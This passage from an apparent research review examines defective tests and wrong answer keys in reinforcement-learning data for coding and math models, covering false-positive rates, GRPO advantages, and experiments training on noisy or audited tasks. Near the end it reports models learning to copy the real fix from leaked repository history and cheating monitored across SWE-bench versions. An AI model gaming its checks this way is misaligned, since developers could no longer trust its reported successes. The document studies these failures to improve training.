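The two groups used different models and attempts, and Rajan left out some tasks. Even so, Rajan's 40.3% is close to the 43.5% from Yao and colleagues, which suggests that they found similar numbers of differences but judged them very differently. Of the 47 attempts that reached Rajan's strict review, 12 were confirmed wrong, 20 were harmless and 15 remained uncertain. Yao and colleagues' second agent apparently let far more through. Without human labels for a shared set of attempts, it is impossible to say which standard is more accurate.

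The 64.0% figure is the least reliable, because only about half of the attempts it includes also failed when the agent examined them individually. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague instructions, since a test written for one attempt can penalize another that follows a different but reasonable reading of the instructions.

Yao and colleagues counted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts across five benchmarks as wrong. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which contributed only 28 attempts. Nearly two-thirds of those 4,487 attempts came from DeepSWE, and without it the overall rate would be 18.6%.

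### A better searcher finds more

Another weakness of rates found by searching for wrong patches is that they depend on the searcher as well as the tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 search for wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and at first reported success on 14. A later comparison of the changed lines with the reference patches showed that, for three of these tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, which left 11 tasks (22.4%).

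The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 57.8% on the same tasks with the same tests, apparently as an average over three runs. Its first run succeeded on 28 tasks, but at least one of the three runs produced a wrong patch for 35 (71%), so repeating the search also raises the rate. The model could see part of the reference patch in these runs, and when it could not, the rate was 32.0%.

Stricter definitions lower the rate again. The original audit's rate would be 16.3% if it counted only patches that a person had labelled as clear cases, and 8.2% if it counted only patches that differ from the reference on an input the issue describes. The possible rates for one set of 49 tasks therefore range from 8% to 71%. All of these tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so none of these rates describes the whole benchmark.

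The search on R2E-Gym was much smaller, with usable results for 16 tasks. Rajan first counted four tasks where a wrong patch passed the tests, but for two of them the patches were probably equivalent to the reference, so the count is two to four. Rajan had not stored the patches and had to rely on the model's descriptions of them. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 50%, so Liu and colleagues' figure from 3,515 tasks is much more informative.

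Searching for wrong patches that pass the tests can still find defects that reading misses. Dan and colleagues named insufficient tests as the main fault in only 4.7% of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks. After they repaired the benchmark, Rajan's search found a wrong passing patch for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. For another 35, it found passing patches that the probes could not confirm as right or wrong. The same kind of search succeeded on 8.0% of DeepSWE tasks and 3.2% of Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks.

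A search can also miss faulty verifiers. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where the verifier checks scientific outputs, a single search succeeded on one of 67 tasks, and an agent with an hour per task succeeded on none of 61. Rajan then altered the reference solutions' outputs to make them clearly wrong, much as Li and colleagues had done. Five of 40 verifiers (12.5%) accepted at least one altered output, and neither search had found any of those five.

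Rates per rewarded attempt depend less on a searcher's ingenuity, because the attempts already exist. They still depend on the probes and reviews.

### Repair tests need checking too

Tests that a model writes to tighten a loose test suite may themselves be defective. For the SWE-bench Verified tasks that needed repair, Rajan had a model write 111 tests to block the wrong patches. Three tests produced an error and three did not run. Of the other 105, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so they would reject the solution that the task's makers consider correct.

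The faults were ordinary programming mistakes. One test imported a class incorrectly, another passed the same argument twice, and a third checked for the opposite of a function's documented behavior. A model judge that only read the tests had approved all three.

Across four versions of the procedure, the judge approved 92 tests as blocking a particular wrong patch. Rajan could settle 61 of these verdicts by running the tests. Only 31 (51%) of the 61 tests passed on the reference and failed on the wrong patch, as the judge had concluded. Another 14 failed on the reference, and 16 passed on both patches, so they did not block the wrong one. In the version without any execution check, the judge marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

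The 61.9% comes from tests for only 11 tasks, and results vary greatly by model, so it should not be taken as a general rate for model-written tests. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports failure rates from 13.4% for GPT-5.4 to 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, counting wrong expectations, empty placeholders and code that would not run.

Running each new test on the reference patch removes most of these faults with little effort, but it has the same limits as the admission check. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid model-written tests and found that 28% required behaviour the specification did not request. If the reference patch happens to behave that way, such a test passes the check and makes the task over-restrictive. For SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it accepted the reference patch and every passing patch they had not labelled a false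 positive. This stricter rule left 493 tests on 143 tasks.

For 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith, Rajan produced a test that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails. None of the tests written for the other 34 met both conditions. All nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces and the 12 on DeepSWE have such a test. The new DeepSWE tests rejected 31 of the 437 passing attempts at the affected tasks, including the 12 already confirmed as wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which may be further wrong fixes or correct solutions that the new tests wrongly reject.

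## What training on defective tasks does to a model

How much a defective task harms a model depends on how the training program turns rewards into updates. Most experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. In GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and the training program compares the rewards of those attempts.

### The advantage formula

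Each attempt gets an *advantage*. If it is positive, the update makes the attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the formula. For eight attempts with rewards r₁ to r₈, the advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

When every reward is 1 or 0 and the verifier accepts a share p of the attempts, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). An accepted attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a rejected one has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

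| Eight attempts | Accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 4 wrong, no verifier errors | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 correct, 4 wrong, one correct attempt rejected | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 correct, 4 wrong, one wrong attempt accepted | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 8 correct, one rejected | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 wrong, one accepted | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Any mixture, all rejected | 0 | none | 0 |

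In the second row, the verifier rejects a correct attempt, changing its advantage from +1.00 to −0.77, the same as for the four wrong attempts. Training then makes that correct solution less likely, though it still reinforces the other three correct attempts. When all eight attempts are wrong and the verifier accepts one, there are no correct attempts to offset the mistake, and the accepted attempt gets the largest advantage in the table.

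Some training recipes, including one by Liu and colleagues, leave out the division by the standard deviation. This changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

If the verifier rejects all eight attempts, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by the standard deviation, which is also zero.) The task uses computing time but teaches the model nothing. This happens with unsolvable tasks, tests that no reasonable patch can pass, and sound tasks that are too hard for the model. A verifier that accepts everything has the same effect, because eight rewards of 1 also give eight advantages of zero.

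A defect can therefore steer the model only through a *mixed group*, in which some attempts earn reward and others don't. The answer key for the rabbit problem in NuminaMath is 17/24, but the correct answer is 4/7. If the model guesses 17/24 in one of eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and any attempt that works out 4/7 gets −0.38. If no attempt gives 17/24, the wrong key has no effect.

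Silent groups are common even in ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on R2E-Gym, 51.6% of the attempts in the first 127 updates belonged to silent groups, in which all eight attempts received the same reward. About two-thirds of these were in groups where every attempt failed. They dropped a task after three complete failures in a row, which saved computing time but made no measurable difference to accuracy.

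### Wrong keys that the model can and cannot reach

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer key *active* if the model has some chance of producing it and *inactive* if it has none. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, since a wrong answer that the model gives 1% of the time will appear in about 8% of groups of eight sampled answers.

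Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems after replacing between 10% and 90% of the answer keys. Inactive replacements were strings the model was very unlikely to write. Active replacements were wrong answers the model had just produced, so they always rewarded at least one wrong answer. The table gives the model's average score on six math benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

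| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive keys, the model could learn from only 80 problems but still gained 11.4 points. With 90% active keys, it ended 3.1 points below where it started. Scores for the two kinds of key differed by less than 2 points between 30% and 70%, but by more than 6 points at 10%. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so it may be partly due to chance variation between runs.

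A fixed wrong key in a released collection would be active only some of the time, so the right-hand column is close to a worst case. Keys written by models are probably active more often than keys garbled by scanning, because another model can easily make the same plausible mistake.

The harm also takes time to appear. With half of the keys wrong, the model's most common answers to the mislabelled problems at first gained accuracy about as quickly as its answers to the other problems, and fell behind only later. Yang and colleagues used this early progress to repair keys during training. They replaced a key with the model's most common answer when that answer was becoming more frequent and had also been the most common in earlier passes. At 50% noise, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active keys and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones.

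The distinction also appears in an experiment with a single problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one question about wind pressure on a sail. The correct answer is the cube root of 2048, about 12.7, but the answer key in the source dataset was 12.8. They tried several keys and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

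| Key used in training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the original key | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929725, a wrong answer that it never reached | 64.4% |
| No reward for answers | 65.4% |
| Before training | 36.0% |

Training with the unreachable key worked about as well as training with no reward. In both cases, the improvement came mainly from a separate part of the training objective that encourages varied output. Training with the reachable wrong key produced a final score about 8 points lower than training with no reward, but still 21 points above the model's starting score. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gains in their experiments to the model learning to format its answers as expected. A large improvement over the starting model is therefore poor evidence that the keys were right.

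### Re-checking labels that were supposed to be wrong

Results like these led some researchers to conclude that reinforcement learning tolerates bad labels. Zhu and Kang dispute two such claims. According to them, Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on incorrect labels, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what it achieved with clean labels. Lv and colleagues reported large gains with up to 40% of the rewards flipped at random.

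Random flips are a milder fault than a wrong answer key. If the verifier flips each reward with probability ε, a correct attempt earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the difference is 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.4 the difference is only 0.2, but it still favours correct attempts. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang similarly object that most verifiers are fixed programs whose mistakes do not vary at random.

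Zhu and Kang dispute the other claim, arguing that many of the "incorrect" labels were correct. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the answer key. Zhu and Kang read 20 of them, chosen at random, and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the comparison program failed to recognize the same answer in a different form.

They then had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, and used a comparison program and a GPT-5 judge to find labels that matched one of them. They removed the matching labels, 16.4% of the total, which left 12,769 problems. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100 decisions. However, 8 of the 20 labels in the first sample were correct, which gives an interval of 22–61%, above the 16.4% removed. That sample may have been unlucky, or GPT-5 Pro may have missed some valid answers.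 If correct labels remain in the set, the experiment understates the harm.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining wrong labels than when trained on clean ones, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang allowed several tries per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than it had before training.

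The training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with clean ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. The problem therefore could not be detected from the reward.

Training with random whole numbers as keys did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. Inactive keys had only a mild effect in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but a model can sometimes guess a random whole number. When only one of the 16 attempts in a group matches the key, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87. This set also had no correct keys to counteract the effect of such guesses.

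Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong labels. Scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. They conclude that no level of noise is safe. The evidence is weakest at low error rates, which are the most relevant to collections with error rates of a few percent. On a test of 500 problems, a single score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of 1.5 points could easily be chance.

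Zhu and Kang found that changing the training method did not make up for wrong labels. With half of the labels wrong, they tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO, including one designed for noisy rewards. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels. They did not test Yang and colleagues' method of replacing suspect keys during training.

### Correcting human errors in database queries

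The math labels were deliberately wrong, so Zhu and Kang studied errors that people had made in BIRD, a collection of questions paired with queries in the database language SQL. They sampled 600 training items. One team member proposed corrections where needed, and another checked the result. They corrected 372 of the items (62%).

All five models tested, which had 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected versions of these items than when trained on the originals. The test consisted of 498 BIRD questions, 161 of which the company Arcwise had corrected, so errors in the test should not have favoured the original data. The corrected training and test queries may follow similar conventions for interpreting vague questions, which could account for part of the gain.

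These models lost about as much performance from training on BIRD, where 62% of items are faulty, as the math model lost from training on entirely wrong labels. The two losses are hard to compare directly because the tasks, models and tests all differ. BIRD does show that mistakes by careful human annotators can seriously harm training, even for large models.

### Training on original and audited software tasks

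After auditing SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on 512 original tasks and 512 audited ones, with three runs per set and about 10,000 attempts per run. The two sets shared 314 tasks, were closely matched in difficulty, and had the same number of tasks that the model had never solved before training. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

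The table gives the average share of attempts that solved held-out tasks, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% ± 2.1 | 53.5% ± 2.1 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% ± 1.1 | 56.2% ± 1.3 |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% ± 1.0 | 57.3% ± 3.7 |

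Models trained on the audited tasks gained 2.4 points more on Verified and 2.7 more on Pro than models trained on the original tasks. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when each run's gains were averaged across the two, every audited run gained more than every original run. If the two sets of tasks were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

The gap between the original-task and audited runs opened late, much as the harm appeared late in Yang and colleagues' math experiment. On a separate development set of 100 tasks, the original-task runs peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, when the audited runs scored 53.0%. The main results use each run's best checkpoint on the development set, so they leave out most of the original-task runs' decline.

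Dropping the tasks that a model never solves is a common filter and takes much less work than auditing. Zhang and colleagues tested it by replacing the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks the model sometimes solved. Training on the filtered set improved the starting model by an average of 0.9 points across both benchmarks, compared with 1.4 for the unfiltered set and 3.9 for the audited one. Without one poor run, the filtered average would be 2.3, so the filter may have a small benefit, but three runs are too few to establish it.

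Because of the advantage formula, this filter does little about defects. Across the three runs on original tasks, the 57 never-solved tasks with a test that rejects correct fixes produced only 21 of the 2,365 mixed groups. The 85 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved produced 461, or 19.5%. Dropping never-solved tasks therefore removes 40% of the flawed tasks but only about 4% of the mixed groups from flawed tasks.

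One of the 85 is the pandas task that requires the developers' exact warning text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only the test of the wording. Under the standard formula, each of the two would get +1.73 and each of the four −0.58. Training therefore teaches the model to recall or guess a sentence, and it makes the four other fixes less likely even though their only known fault is the warning's wording.

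Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by removing the disputed assertions and re-running the tests on attempts that had earned no reward. They could do this fully for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks. Of 515 failed attempts at those tasks, 153 (30%) then passed, and more than half of the mixed groups contained at least one such attempt.

The improvement may also come from training on harder tasks. The never-solved tasks that survived the audit had rewards the model could eventually earn, and they produced 6.9% of the mixed groups in the audited runs, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original runs. The experiment cannot separate this benefit from the benefit of removing bad signals.

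In a larger comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on the 7,500 tasks their judge had kept and on 7,500 others drawn in the same proportions from the three collections. The model trained on the kept tasks did better at all five checkpoints they compared. But only 657 of the control tasks, about 9%, had passed the judge, compared with 42% of the full pool, so the control group was worse than an ordinary collection. The result shows that the judge can separate better tasks from worse ones, but the gain is probably larger than a developer would get by filtering a typical collection.

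### Stronger tests with and without a benefit

Those comparisons changed which tasks the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues also ran one that kept the same audited tasks but added tests against false positives to 143 of the 512. The added tests changed the score by −0.1 points on Verified and +1.1 on Pro (last row of the results), both well within the variation between runs.

The model had barely adapted to the new tests. Its training reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than in the runs without those tests, but a stricter test lowers the reward even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore applied the new tests to patches from two of the earlier runs. Patches from the models trained with the new tests passed only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the patches from those earlier runs.

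Liu and colleagues got a different result when they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 tasks whose tests their judge had classified as too loose, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. The model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified by step 200 with the strengthened tests, but never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps with the original ones. Only the tests differed, so task selection cannot explain the gap.

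| | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Tasks in each set | 512 | 4,889 |
| Tasks with strengthened tests | 143 (28%) | all |
| Behaviour the new tests mainly check | existing features that a patch might break | the fix that the issue requests |
| Runs per set | 3 | 1 |
| Steps | 80 | at least 350 |
| Change on SWE-bench Verified | −0.1 points | at least +3.6 points at step 200 |

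The share of tasks that were changed could alone explain the difference. If the benefit is proportional to that share, a 3.6-point gain would shrink to about 1 point when only 28% of the tasks have new tests. Zhang and colleagues' runs varied too much to detect an effect that small. Their Verified result is compatible with a true change of roughly 2.4 points in either direction, and their Pro result is far less precise.

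The two groups also added different kinds of tests. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if the original, unfixed code passed it, so none of their tests can check whether a patch fixes the reported bug. In a sample of passing patches from training, these tests caught about a quarter of the false positives. They missed the others mostly because those tasks had no new tests. Liu and colleagues wanted tests that expose partial fixes. About 84% of the tests they added to SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE tasks fail on the unfixed code, as do 51% of those they added to R2E-Gym tasks.

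The 3.6-point gap could also be due to chance, because Liu and colleagues compared only one run per set. In their other experiments, runs of the same recipe differed by up to about 2 points. The gap is larger than that, and the run with the strengthened tests scored higher at every checkpoint, but checkpoints from a single run are not independent evidence.

Benchmark scores may also understate the benefit. SWE-bench tests accept some wrong patches too, so a model that learned to write fewer wrong patches would not necessarily score higher.

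### Leaked solutions and learned shortcuts

Some false positives reward a model for changing how it works on a task. The containers that Liu and colleagues used for software tasks originally included the project's full history, with the real fix in later commits, so a model could find the fix with a single command and no internet access.

In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model and no countermeasure, the share of attempts that looked at this later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking at it raised the average reward by 0.30. Tests cannot detect this shortcut, because the copied patch is correct. Liu and colleagues removed the later history from the containers for their main experiments.

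In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used its task-quality judge and also monitored each attempt for cheating. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures do not separate the effect of cleaner tasks from that of the monitoring.

### Larger models and longer training

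Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and a few hundred to a few thousand tasks. Developers of frontier models can train much larger models on many more tasks, usually from a mix of subjects. The main exception on model size is the BIRD experiment, which used models with up to 685 billion parameters, but it used only 600 items and updated only a small set of added parameters.

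In an experiment closer to a developer's own practice, the Qwen Team trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without filtering out tasks that had unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, but not noticeably on SWE-bench Verified. This is encouraging, but two training curves for one model cannot show how the benefit changes with scale.

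The effect of a given defect could grow or shrink as models improve. A test that requires an exact, unstated error message gives no training signal if the model never produces that message. A larger model that remembers the project's code may produce it occasionally, so that some attempts in a group pass while others fail, and training then rewards recall. Stronger models also write fewer wrong patches, so a loose test has fewer to reward. The experiments with small models do not show which effect would be larger.

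Even a modest difference in model size can affect how well a model retains mastered tasks over a long training run. Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models on the same tasks with the same settings, and stopped giving each model the tasks it had mastered. Between steps 350 and 500, the smaller model's average reward on its mastered tasks fell from about 0.95 to 0.85, while the larger model's stayed near 0.97.
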